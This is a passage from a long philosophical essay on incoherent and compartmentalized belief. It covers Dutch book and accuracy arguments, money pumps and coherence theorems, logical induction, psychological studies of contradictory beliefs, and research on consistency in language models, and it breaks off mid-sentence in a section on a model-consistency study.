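Now suppose that the café owner's two credences belong to different compartments. When she orders food, she gives rain a credence of 0.7 and no rain 0.3. When she plans the terrace, she gives each 0.5. She is coherent within each situation. A bookmaker who meets her only while she is ordering food cannot sell her a ticket on no rain for 50 cents, because she thinks it is worth 30. To guarantee a profit, he has to deal with her in both situations, for instance by selling her a ticket on rain for 70 cents while she orders food, then buying it back for 50 cents while she plans the terrace.

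She can make the same loss without a bookmaker. Suppose ingredients for soup cost $70 and bring in $100 only if it rains, while hired terrace furniture costs $50 and brings in $100 only if it stays dry. If she orders both, she loses $20 in any weather, even though the suppliers aren't working together or trying to exploit her. She loses because the two compartments share a bank account, but the loss also depends on the prices. If the soup and the furniture together cost less than $100, the same credences would lead her to a sure profit.

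Miller's *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (2022) discusses a similar case from Christensen. A husband and wife disagree about the weather, and a bookmaker who bets with both of them can drain their joint account. Christensen does not think this makes either of them irrational, since two reasonable people can start from different assumptions. Miller is concerned that they have no reliable way to agree, because they have no third party whom both trust and two people who disagree cannot form a majority. A divided agent that notices a clash between its compartments is in much the same position, because it cannot tell from the clash which credence is better. It also has fewer options than the couple, who could open separate accounts.

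Even an incoherent agent can avoid the loss if it considers its decisions together. If the café owner wrote both orders on one sheet of paper, she would see that she was about to spend $120 to get $100. She could then cancel one without deciding how likely it was to rain. Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that a bookmaker can exploit an agent who is good at logic and mathematics, and who prefers to be better off, only if the agent makes its decisions separately. Pruss (2014) describes a way of valuing bets that has a similar effect. It values a package of bets that pays a dollar in every case at a dollar, whatever the agent would pay for each bet alone. Under this rule, only some incoherent credences allow a Dutch book.

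Rabinowicz therefore regards coherence as a safeguard for agents that decide one thing at a time. All real agents do this to some extent, because it takes effort to consider many choices together, especially choices months apart. An agent with compartments needs the safeguard more than most. If it follows the decision rule in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, which uses one credence function at a time, it can place both orders and maximize expected utility each time. Its compartments keep it from drawing absurd conclusions from conflicting beliefs, but they also keep it from noticing that the two orders add up to a loss.

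### The accuracy argument

An agent that never bet could avoid Dutch books, but incoherence would still make its credences less accurate. A common way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence is to take its distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and square it. Adding up the results for the café owner's original credences, and for a nearby coherent pair, gives:

| Credences in rain and in no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
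|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate in both cases, so she could have known that it was better before she knew anything about the weather. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this is always possible. For any incoherent credences c, there are coherent credences c* such that

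I(c*, w) < I(c, w) for every possible world w

where I(c, w) is the inaccuracy of c if w is the actual world. No alternative beats a coherent set of credences in this way. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended the argument to a wider class of measures of inaccuracy and presented it as a reason for coherence that has nothing to do with money.

The argument also applies across compartments. If the café owner gives rain a credence of 0.7 when she orders food and 0.5 when she plans the terrace, each compartment is coherent, so no alternative to either credence is more accurate both if it rains and if it doesn't. But if both compartments count equally, using 0.6 in both would reduce her total inaccuracy about rain from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rained, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it didn't, the same figures as in the table.

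The gain is small, and a perfectly coherent agent can still be badly informed. If it rained, a coherent neighbour with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in no rain would have an inaccuracy of 1.28, almost four times the café owner's. A weather forecast may improve an agent's accuracy much more than a check for coherence.

### Money pumps and expected utility

Incoherent preferences can also cost an agent money. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Starting with tea, she pays a cent to swap it for water, another to swap the water for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She now has the drink she started with and three cents less. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses cases like this to test alleged requirements of rationality. He asks whether an otherwise rational agent that violates one of them would sometimes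 pay for what it could have kept for free, even if it knew in advance which choices it would face.

Rabinowicz finds that knowing in advance only sometimes helps. Suppose the trader will leave as soon as the tea drinker refuses a swap. She knows she would accept the third swap, so if she accepted the second she would end up with tea and three cents less. She would rather have water and one cent less, so she accepts the first swap and refuses the second. But suppose the trader will make three offers whatever she does, repeating any swap she refuses. Then she expects to accept the last offer in any case, and the same reasoning leads her to accept all three.

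Some writers on AI have drawn a much broader conclusion, that a sufficiently advanced machine would not waste resources like this and so would behave as though it maximized expected utility. Yudkowsky defends a version of this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which appeals to a large family of "coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that none of the theorems people cite supports the conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but not that an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain credences rather than preferences.

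Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Suppose a woman prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor her long-lost wedding album to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has a gap in her preferences, and expected utility theory cannot represent them.

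A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering her the album for the egg, and then the same egg, slightly chipped, for the album. Since she has no preference in either trade, she might accept both and end up with a damaged egg when she could have kept a perfect one. Thornley answers that she can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She may still swap the egg for the album, but she will not then take the chipped egg. If her preferences don't run in a circle and she can foresee the offers, the policy never requires her to act against a preference, and it protects her from every money pump of this kind.

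A commenter on Thornley's essay objected that he was attacking a position nobody held. The commenter said that a very powerful machine could violate the axioms in one tiny respect that never mattered, and doubted that the writers Thornley quoted would deny this. Thornley answered that he was also rejecting the weaker claim that every agent violating the axioms would waste something in at least one possible situation. Another reply is that the woman with the egg does maximize expected utility, if her utilities depend on her whole history of choices and not only on what she ends up with. But such utilities can fit any pattern of behaviour, so they give no reason to expect one pattern over another.

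Thornley seems right that the theorems alone do not establish that capable machines will maximize expected utility. His policy is less helpful to an agent whose preferences conflict. The tea drinker could follow it only by refusing swaps she wants to make. The agent also has to remember, at each choice, what it has already turned down. If its compartments did not share this information, it could accept the album in one and the chipped egg in another.

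### Measuring incoherence

Coherence requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, so no finite agent is fully coherent. An argument that only divides agents into coherent and incoherent ones is therefore of limited use. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring incoherence by the size of the sure loss. Because a bookmaker can double any loss by doubling the stakes, they divide the loss by a measure of how much is at stake. The café owner loses 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets. Dividing that loss by the tickets' combined face value of $2 gives a rate of 0.10, and dividing it by the $1.20 she paid gives about 0.17. If her credences had been 0.7 and 0.31, she would have lost one cent, or 0.005 of the face value.

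Another approach is to measure how far an agent's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel used such measures to explain why an agent that cannot be coherent should still try to come close. They showed that, for suitable measures, an agent that moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences benefits at every step. If the café owner moved halfway there, from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.45, her sure loss would fall to 10 cents. Her inaccuracy would fall from 0.34 to 0.325 if it rained, and from 0.74 to 0.725 if it didn't.

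If she moved to 0.5 and 0.5 instead, she would be fully coherent, but her inaccuracy if it rained would rise from 0.34 to 0.50. An agent that resolves a conflict by changing the more accurate of its two credences can become more coherent but less accurate.

A betting measure of incoherence depends on the worst set of bets that anyone could offer the agent, but the agent's actual losses depend on the choices it faces. It may lose a lot of money through a small incoherence that affects thousands of purchases, and it will lose nothing through a large one about a subject that never affects its decisions.

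### Checking 138 beliefs

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued that minds like ours cannot search everything they remember, also calculated how much work it would take to check beliefs for consistency. A truth table lists every way a set of simple statements could be true or false. Beliefs built from those statements are consistent if at least one line of the table makes all the beliefs true. Each additional statement doubles the number of lines, so 138 independent statements need 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

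Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line in the time that light takes to cross a proton, which is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres wide:

- Time per line: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres ÷ 3.0 × 10⁸ metres per second ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds
- Time for the whole table: 3.5 × 10⁴¹ × 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ seconds

That is about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe, and people have far more than 138 beliefs. Full coherence demands even more, because a complete set of probabilities would assign a number to every line of the table.

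Compartments make the task much easier. If the agent divides the 138 statements into six compartments of 23, it has to check only 6 × 2²³ lines, or about 50 million, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. But this check cannot detect conflicts between compartments.

An agent doesn't have to write out the whole table, however. If it believes that the shop is open, it can ignore the half in which the shop is closed. Modern programs for this kind of problem use such shortcuts, and they record combinations that have failed, much as de Kleer's system did with its "nogoods". Engineers use these programs to check circuit designs with hundreds of thousands of variables. Cherniak's figure therefore applies only to one very slow method. But no known method is fast on every problem, and for beliefs about "all" or "some" members of an infinite collection there may be no method that always gives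 an answer. A capable agent can probably find many of its contradictions with little computation, but it can't be sure of finding them all.

### Believing each claim but not the whole book

Even an agent with unlimited computing power might have a reason to keep inconsistent beliefs. The usual example is the preface paradox, which Makinson described in 1965: Anna believes every claim in her history book, and also that the book contains a mistake. How sure she should be of a mistake depends on the length of the book. With 100 independent claims and a credence of 0.99 in each, her credence that they are all true should be

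0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

She should therefore have a credence of about 0.63 that at least one claim is false. It is debatable whether that is enough for belief, but with a longer book her credence would clearly be high enough. It should be about 0.95 for 300 claims and just over 0.99 for 459. With 459 claims, she should be at least as sure that the book contains a mistake as she is of any claim in it.

The figures depend on the claims being independent. If all 100 came from one archive and were either all true or all false, the chance that they were all true would be 0.99, and she would have little reason to expect a mistake.

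When the claims are independent, consistency has a serious downside. If Anna stopped believing that the book contains a mistake, she would be overconfident. She has no reason to give up one claim rather than another, and if she gave up all 100, she would expect to lose 99 true beliefs to get rid of one false one.

Because her credences are coherent, no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her, and no other credences are certain to be more accurate. The main arguments for coherence therefore give her no reason to make her beliefs consistent.

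An agent may need inconsistent beliefs to act well. An engineer who is 99 percent sure that each of 100 independent parts will work can reasonably rely on any one of them in a minor repair. If a machine needs all 100, she should install a backup. She would be wrong to combine her beliefs about the parts and conclude that the machine could not fail.

### Logical induction

An agent that is still working something out, as Watson was, cannot meet the Dutch book standard. A bookmaker who has seen the proof of a logical truth can make a sure profit from a single bet with any agent whose credence in that truth is below 1.

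Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose an alternative standard based on a market. Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language. The price is the agent's credence in the statement, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders see the prices so far and decide how many shares to buy or sell. They may use any strategy computable in polynomial time, which means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

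Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by valuing its holdings under every way the truth might still turn out, given basic logic and the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the agent if, over all the days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has paid, but that amount is limited. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader of the permitted kind can exploit it.

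Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. Roughly, if a trader adjusts its orders gradually as prices change, there are always prices at which it would not trade. The program combines many such traders into one, adds more each day, and sets its prices so that the combined trader has nothing to gain. Without gradual adjustment, a trader could buy the statement "my price is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so no price would stop the trading.

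A logical inductor can be incoherent on any particular day. If it prices an unproved statement at 70 cents and its negation at 50 cents, a trader can sell it one share of each for $1.20, pay out a dollar and keep 20 cents. The standard allows this because the gain is limited. But if the gap stayed at 20 cents, or kept returning to it, the trader could repeat the deal without limit, so the agent has to close the gap eventually, though not by any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices become coherent in the limit, even for statements that nobody can ever prove or disprove.

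The agent also learns patterns before it can prove them. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the agent learns to give a credence of about 0.1 to any particular one being a 7. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the agent eventually learns to expect one of these outputs before the program finishes.

An agent can therefore be hard to exploit without being coherent at any stage, provided that its opponents also have limited computing power. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes a related point about advanced machines. If a machine went in circles only because avoiding them was too hard to compute, people would not be able to detect the circles either, and might as well treat its preferences as coherent.

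Garrabrant and colleagues call their program impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees mostly concern the long run, and the known bounds on how long they might take to hold are poor. A logical inductor could make large mistakes for a million days and still meet the standard, so the theorem offers little assurance about a decision an agent has to make tomorrow.

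## Inconsistent beliefs in competent people

Nobody has perfectly coherent beliefs, yet plenty of people are very good at difficult work. Lewis's two maps of Princeton show that a capable person can hold conflicting beliefs, but not how common such conflicts are, how capable people manage them, or whether more consistent people do better. Psychologists, psychiatrists and economists have each studied part of this.

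### Scientists and their first theories

Children form theories about the world before anyone teaches them science. They think that air is empty space, because they can't see or feel it, and that the Sun goes around the Earth. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2023) reviews evidence that these early theories survive a scientific education.

In the best-known experiment, from 2012, the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 scientific statements true or false as quickly as they could, according to Scientific American. Some statements agreed with intuition, such as "the Moon goes round the Earth", while others had the same form but conflicted with it, such as "the Earth goes round the Sun". The students were slower and less accurate on the statements that conflicted with intuition, even though they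 had learned the science years before.

The effect persists after decades of knowing the science. Shtulman and Harrington gave a similar test to 104 younger adults (average age about 20) and 48 older adults (average age 65). The early theories still interfered more than four decades after people had learned the scientific ones. Science professors were more accurate than non-scientists but showed the same lag. In other studies, biologists under time pressure took longer to confirm that plants are alive than that animals are, and physicists tended to accept the claim that the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light.

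Shtulman and Young point out a weakness in these studies of experts. The professors judged statements on topics from optics to illness, most of them outside their own fields, and a biologist who studies cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than other people do. The results therefore provide little evidence about the beliefs that scientists use at work.

Hesitation also may not reveal a belief. In everyday speech, "weight" means something like heaviness in the hand, so someone could consistently believe that air has weight in the physicist's sense but not in the everyday sense. Better evidence that the old theory persists comes from people with Alzheimer's disease, who lose some of their ability to suppress a first response and return to the intuitive answers even when they have plenty of time.

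Shtulman and Young tried to make the scientific answers easier to reach. Between statements, they showed 100 undergraduates either scientific or everyday pictures. When the statements concerned weight, for example, some students saw force diagrams and others saw barbells. Students who saw the scientific pictures were more accurate on counterintuitive statements than the other students, but no faster. A lesson that corrected common misconceptions had the same effect on another 138 students.

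It seems more likely that the students thought of both answers and suppressed one than that they switched compartments, as Lewis changed maps when he boarded the train. If the pictures had switched them to a separate scientific compartment, they should also have answered faster. Suppressing an answer takes a little time each time, which hardly matters to a physicist with a week to check a calculation but might matter to someone who has to decide in seconds.

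### Dead and alive

Psychologists have often cited belief in conspiracy theories as evidence that people believe contradictory claims. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 British psychology students to rate their agreement with several theories about the death of Princess Diana from 1 to 7. Students who gave more credit to the theory that she faked her own death also gave more credit to the theory that business enemies of the al-Fayed family killed her. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A second study, of 102 students, found a correlation of 0.21 between how credible they found the claim that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound and how credible they found the claim that he was still alive.

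Wood and colleagues attributed this to a broader belief that the authorities were hiding something, which made any unofficial account more attractive. When they controlled for that belief, the link between the two bin Laden theories disappeared.

Neither correlation shows that any particular student held both beliefs. Agreement that Diana faked her death averaged only 1.52 out of 7. The bin Laden scores combined students' agreement with each theory and their ratings of how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering it was. A detective can find two suspects plausible without contradicting herself, for example by giving each a 40% chance of being the culprit.

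Hagen (2018) criticized the study in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*. In *Just Dead, Not Alive*, van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023) later tested a simpler explanation, that the correlation comes mostly from people who reject both theories. Suppose ten people rate two incompatible theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight believe the official account and give both theories a 1. One person gives the first theory a 4 and the second a 2, and the last person does the reverse. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.52, even though nobody agrees with both theories.

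Van Prooijen and colleagues did not reanalyse the original data. They ran four new studies with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and asked the participants whether they believed the official account of each event as well as how far they agreed with two contradictory alternatives. Pooling the results gave these correlations:

| Participants | Correlation between contradictory theories |
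|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| Those who believed the official account | 0.43 |
| Those who rejected the official account | −0.13 |
| Those who rejected it, where one theory had the person dead and the other alive | −0.25 |

People who rejected the official account were therefore, if anything, less likely to accept one theory if they accepted its rival, especially when the contradiction was obvious. There were exceptions. For example, among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, those who agreed more that climate change doesn't exist also agreed more that it exists but isn't caused by humans (0.33). Some groups were very small, such as the 29 people who rejected the official account of Elvis Presley's death.

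Van Prooijen and colleagues did find a few participants who endorsed both theories in a pair, but far fewer than the original correlations suggested. Their first survey included some exploratory questions about reflective thinking, but neither team examined how well people who endorsed both theories did at skilled work. The studies are therefore poor evidence that gross contradiction and competence coexist.

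### Delusions about one subject

Psychiatry offers clearer cases of a fixed false belief. A person with the Capgras delusion believes that someone close to them, often a spouse or parent, has been replaced by a lookalike. The delusion can follow a brain injury and also occurs in schizophrenia and dementia. Some patients have no other delusions and can talk sensibly about most things.

In 1979 the neurologists Michael Alexander and Frank Benson and the neuropsychologist Donald Stuss described a 44-year-old man who, after a severe head injury, came to believe that his wife and five children had been replaced by an almost identical family. When the doctors challenged him, he agreed that the story was unbelievable and that he would find it hard to accept from anyone else, but he went on believing it. He felt no anger at the wife who had supposedly left him and was friendly to her supposed replacement.

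William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran (1997) described a young man, known as DS, who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but recognized them on the telephone. His belief that they were impostors thus guided him in one condition and not in the other. But the problem was not fully confined to his parents, as DS also judged that photographs of one model looking in different directions showed different women.

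In other patients the delusion spreads much further. The woman in the original case, which Joseph Capgras and Jean Reboul-Lachaux published in 1923, thought that impostors had replaced her husband many times, and she told the police that people were being held captive in cellars under Paris. Some patients attack the supposed impostor. Hans Förstl and colleagues reviewed 260 published cases of this and related delusions in 1991 and found reports of violence in about 18 percent.

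The contrast resembles the choice facing the agent with the false sum and the bowl of beads. The man with the second family admitted that his belief made no sense and did not try to resolve the conflict, and the damage stayed small. The woman in Paris kept adding explanations, and each one made her original belief fit better but took her further from the truth. This comparison is weak evidence, because she had a wider psychotic illness that could have produced the other beliefs alone.

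It's also unclear how far reasoning is spared. People normally have a measurable emotional response to a familiar face, and Hadyn Ellis and colleagues (1997) found that five Capgras patients lacked it. That could explain why a patient's wife might seem like a stranger. But some patients with other brain injuries also lack the response and never form the delusion. Max Coltheart and other psychologists conclude that Capgras patients must have a second fault, in their ability to reject an implausible idea. On that view, the second fault is general, and it produces only one delusion because the patient has only one strange experience to explain.

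Much of the evidence comes from reports on single patients, written because the patients were unusual, and the doctors often judged the patients' other abilities from conversation. These cases show that someone can hold one absurd belief and still reason about many other things, but not that such a person could do a demanding job.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

Economists have a more precise measure of consistency and have compared it with success outside the laboratory. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide a budget between two accounts 25 times, with the prices of the accounts changing each time. Participants knew that only one account, picked at random with equal odds, would pay out.

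Suppose a participant has a budget of 100 in two of these choices:

| | Price per point, left and right | Points she buys, left and right | What her other selection would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 and 2 | 20 and 40 | 80 |
| Second choice | 2 and 1 | 40 and 20 | 80 |

In the first choice she picked 20 points on the left and 40 on the right when she could have had 40 and 20 with money to spare, so she seems to prefer 20 and 40. In the second she picked 40 and 20 when she could have had 20 and 40 with money to spare, so she seems to prefer 40 and 20. No fixed ranking of the options fits both choices. The conflict would disappear if her budgets were 20 percent smaller, because the option she passed up each time would no longer cost less than her budget. Her consistency score is therefore 0.8, compared with a study average of 0.88 and a score of 1 for perfect consistency.

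Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of the person most involved in each household's finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 percent more wealth, after adjustment for income, education, occupation, age and family. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15 and 19 percent. Controlling for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness made little difference.

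This partly supports the claim that more competent people tend to be more consistent, but it doesn't show that consistency made anyone richer. Wealthy people may have had more practice with financial choices, or the score may partly measure how carefully someone does an online task. The main analysis also left out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, and these probably included some of the worst financial decision-makers. An analysis of wealth in euros, which could include such households, still showed a link, but with less certainty.

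A high score doesn't guarantee good choices either. Someone who puts every point into the left account, even when the right one is cheaper, is perfectly consistent but wastes money. Twenty-nine participants almost always did something like this.

More importantly, the score measures consistency across 25 similar choices made in one sitting. A person could score 1 and still act on one belief at home and a conflicting one at work. Choi and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of an ability that applies across many kinds of decision, but later work casts doubt on this. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and calculated a second score from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.95, but customers' scores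 on the task did not correlate with their scores from shopping.

Another 302 customers made choices about risk, sharing money with a stranger and food, all in an experiment. Their consistency scores on the three tasks correlated at 0.25 to 0.41, so the type of decision wasn't the whole explanation. Consistency seems to carry over better between tasks in the same setting than between settings.

Noise could also hide a real relationship. Chen and colleagues tested whether each person's choices were more consistent than a random reshuffling of them. About 77 percent of customers passed in the experiment but only 23 percent in the supermarket, where seasons, discounts and the time of day also affect what people buy. A general ability could therefore still exist, but the comparison makes a single laboratory score a weak guide to it.

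### Sheep, apples and heavy boots

In *Outside the Laboratory*, Yudkowsky argues that competent people who are careless about evidence in some parts of their lives might understand their own work less well than they seem to. He imagines an apprentice shepherd who has learned to count sheep but stares blankly when asked to count apples. Anyone would suspect that the apprentice doesn't really understand counting. Yudkowsky has the same suspicion about an economist who buys a lottery ticket every week, and about a scientist who runs careful experiments but believes in a spirit world without evidence.

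Yudkowsky argues that experiments work because a person has to interact with the world to learn about it, whether the subject is spirits or medicines. Someone who understood this would see that it applied everywhere, so a scientist who doesn't apply it at home must have learned experimental method as a social convention. Yudkowsky would trust such a scientist less even in the scientist's own field, particularly on questions that evidence and convention haven't already settled.

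Sotala (2010), in *Compartmentalization as a passive phenomenon*, gives a different account of why people fail to connect what they know. He describes a question about what happens to a pen dropped on the Moon. He was about to answer that it would float in place when he remembered that astronauts had walked there without trouble. He already knew about the astronauts and hadn't been hiding the knowledge from himself, but he hadn't connected it to the question.

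No one can check every possible connection between beliefs, so Sotala suspects that beliefs are normally separate and that connecting them takes effort. A commenter on his essay added that evolution had little reason to produce anything better, because a situation that requires two beliefs together will usually bring both to mind. But in a new situation, nothing may prompt the belief a person needs.

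Sotala also thinks separation can be a sensible policy. A beginner doesn't know which rules carry over from one subject to another, so learning each subject from its own evidence is slow but safe. Another commenter gave an example from medicine, in which a vitamin prevents oxidation and oxidation causes a disease, yet a trial finds that the vitamin does nothing for the disease. In a 2009 essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, Phil Goetz went further and argued that people who take every idea to its logical conclusion lose a natural defence against bad ones. He thought this was why converts sometimes follow a religion's harshest rules while people raised in it ignore them. This defence also keeps out good ideas, as does the quarantine Egan argued for.

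Sotala's explanation fits some failures much better than others. A useful test is how someone responds when another person points out the connection. Sotala corrected himself as soon as he thought of the astronauts. But he also describes an informal telephone survey of 30 people. Of those who got the pen question wrong and were then reminded of the astronauts, about half answered that the astronauts had worn heavy boots. They had the relevant fact but lacked the physics to use it. Yudkowsky's scientist isn't failing to notice a connection either, because he has considered whether evidence matters to his belief in spirits and decided that it doesn't.

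Even then, Yudkowsky draws his conclusion too quickly. People can understand a principle and decline to apply it because a belief comforts them or their family shares it. The economist may know exactly how much she loses on the lottery and still enjoy the ticket. The shepherd is a misleading comparison, because he can't count apples even when he tries. A fairer test would be to pay the scientist to design an experiment on spirits. If he designed a good one, he would understand the method well enough, whatever he believed outside work.

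Researchers could check Yudkowsky's prediction about unsettled questions by following scientists with and without such beliefs through a scientific controversy. The timed tests on professors don't check it, because they measured answers to settled questions and didn't measure the quality of the professors' research.

Whether a scientist with inconsistent beliefs is irrational is a separate question from whether she is competent. Bendaña (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, observes that if no rules of rationality apply between compartments, then conflicts between them can't be irrational, however serious they are. But the café owner who ordered both soup and terrace furniture would lose her 20 dollars whether or not her conflicting beliefs were irrational.

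### Help from other people

Much of what looks like one person's competence depends on others. Frege needed Russell to find the contradiction in his system. A scientist who thinks carelessly still has colleagues who question her results, referees who read her papers and rivals who try to repeat her experiments. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands has a public pension, and most workers also have one from an employer, so even a very inconsistent Dutch saver will usually have an income in old age. These arrangements make inconsistency less harmful, and nobody knows how the same people would manage without them.

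The people in these studies also have human brains, which can attend to only a few things at once and forget much of what they learn. These limits keep people from noticing that many of their beliefs conflict. A mind that could recall far more at once might notice its conflicts more often. It might then resolve them sooner than a person would, or build more elaborate explanations to keep a belief it could not give up.

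## How consistent language models are, and whether capability makes them more so

A language model can take in far more text at once than a person can, which should help it notice conflicts within a document, but it may fail to connect what it learned from different documents. Developers train a model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text and adjusting its weights (internal numbers) to improve the predictions. The collection may contain the same fact in English and Swahili, or in an encyclopedia article and a quiz, and training doesn't require the model to store that fact only once.

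### Several copies of one fact

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested whether models store duplicates by training them on the same kind of text written in several codes. A model reads each token as a number, and the basic vocabulary had 16,384 tokens. They made a second code by adding 16,384 to every number, so token 500 became token 16,884. The codes shared no symbols, but the text was otherwise the same. Howe and Wingate used up to eight codes, kept the total amount of text fixed, and trained models with between about one million and one billion weights.

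A model that recognized the eight codes as equivalent could learn from all the text at once, rather than learning each code separately from an eighth of it. The models mostly failed to recognize the equivalence. A model with 42 million weights needed five times as many training steps to predict text equally well with eight codes as with one. Models with more codes also stopped improving sooner, which suggests that the separately learned copies were competing for limited capacity.

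When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting values, a model learned as efficiently as it did with a single code. So a solution shared between codes existed, but training from ordinary random starting values did not produce it.

Howe and Wingate tried teaching the models to translate by adding passages that gave the same text in one code and then in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but with only a few codes their predictions within each code got no better. In a model with 15 million weights, translations began to help only when there were eight codes, or six if the training also penalized large weights. The billion-weight model also improved with eight codes but not with two, and only when about half of its training text was translations. Training a small model directly to represent matching texts alike removed over 80 percent of the harm that multiple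 codes did to its predictions when there were six or eight codes, about a quarter with four, and none with two. Howe and Wingate do not know why the remedies need so many codes.

Another of their experiments used facts about 15,000 invented people. A model trained only on short biographies could complete 84 percent of the facts in them. Adding the same facts to the training as questions and answers lowered that to 19 percent, even though the model could answer nearly all the questions.

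Duplicate copies don't contradict each other as long as the texts behind them agree. But they make contradiction easier, because an update can change one copy and not the other. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest the same may happen in people.

The codes are a deliberately extreme case, since real languages share names, numbers and many words. The models were also small by current standards, and Howe and Wingate ran most of the experiments only once. However, they cite related failures in much larger models. For example, Nitay Calderon and colleagues found in 2026 that leading models could recite many facts in a passage resembling Wikipedia but not in answer to a question. Duplicate storage might explain this, but the models might also store each fact once and fail to retrieve it when questioned.

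### Facts that work in one direction

Elga and Rayo's Jack knew that Beatrice Ogden lived in apartment 23-H, but could not say who lived in 23-H. Language models can fail in the same way. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the shorthand can mislead. "Beatrice is a tenant" does not imply that any given tenant is Beatrice, so a model is right not to reverse it. A fair test reverses the relation as well as the names, such as from "Beatrice lives in 23-H" to "the person who lives in 23-H is Beatrice".

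In May 2026, Howe and Wingate still listed the reversal curse among the well-replicated failures of leading models, but researchers now have several ways to reduce it. One is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in, so that it sometimes has to predict "Beatrice" from "23-H". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that predict text in order. The curse therefore seems to result from how developers usually train models rather than from a fixed limit on what a model can learn.

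However, the remedies may not connect the two directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of training that hide words. Both worked only if the model had to predict, during training, the name it would later need to produce. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign in the models' internal representations of a single fact that the model could use in either direction. The forward and reverse versions looked like separate entries. If so, the training added the missing row to Jack's table without making his mind more unified.

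A model with the reversal curse lacks a belief it should have, which is a failure of closure rather than a conflict between two beliefs it holds.

### One number behind sixteen answers

A model with untidy storage might still give answers that fit together, as Smolin and Wilder found when they accounted for a capable model's 16 answers on a case with a single degree of belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of their three domains. Three of the 16 requests asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets, which for kidney disease looked like this:

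| Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least | Cost of missing a case, if a false alarm costs 1 | Points won on a bet if the patient is ill, with 1 point lost if not |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score should give the same answer to all three requests in a row. Suppose it believes the probability that the patient is ill is 0.25. It should refuse the bet in the top row, since 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, and accept the bet in the next row, since 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. It should likewise screen the patient at a threshold of 20 percent but not at 33.3 percent.

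Smolin and Wilder assumed that a higher degree of belief, z, made a "yes" more likely:

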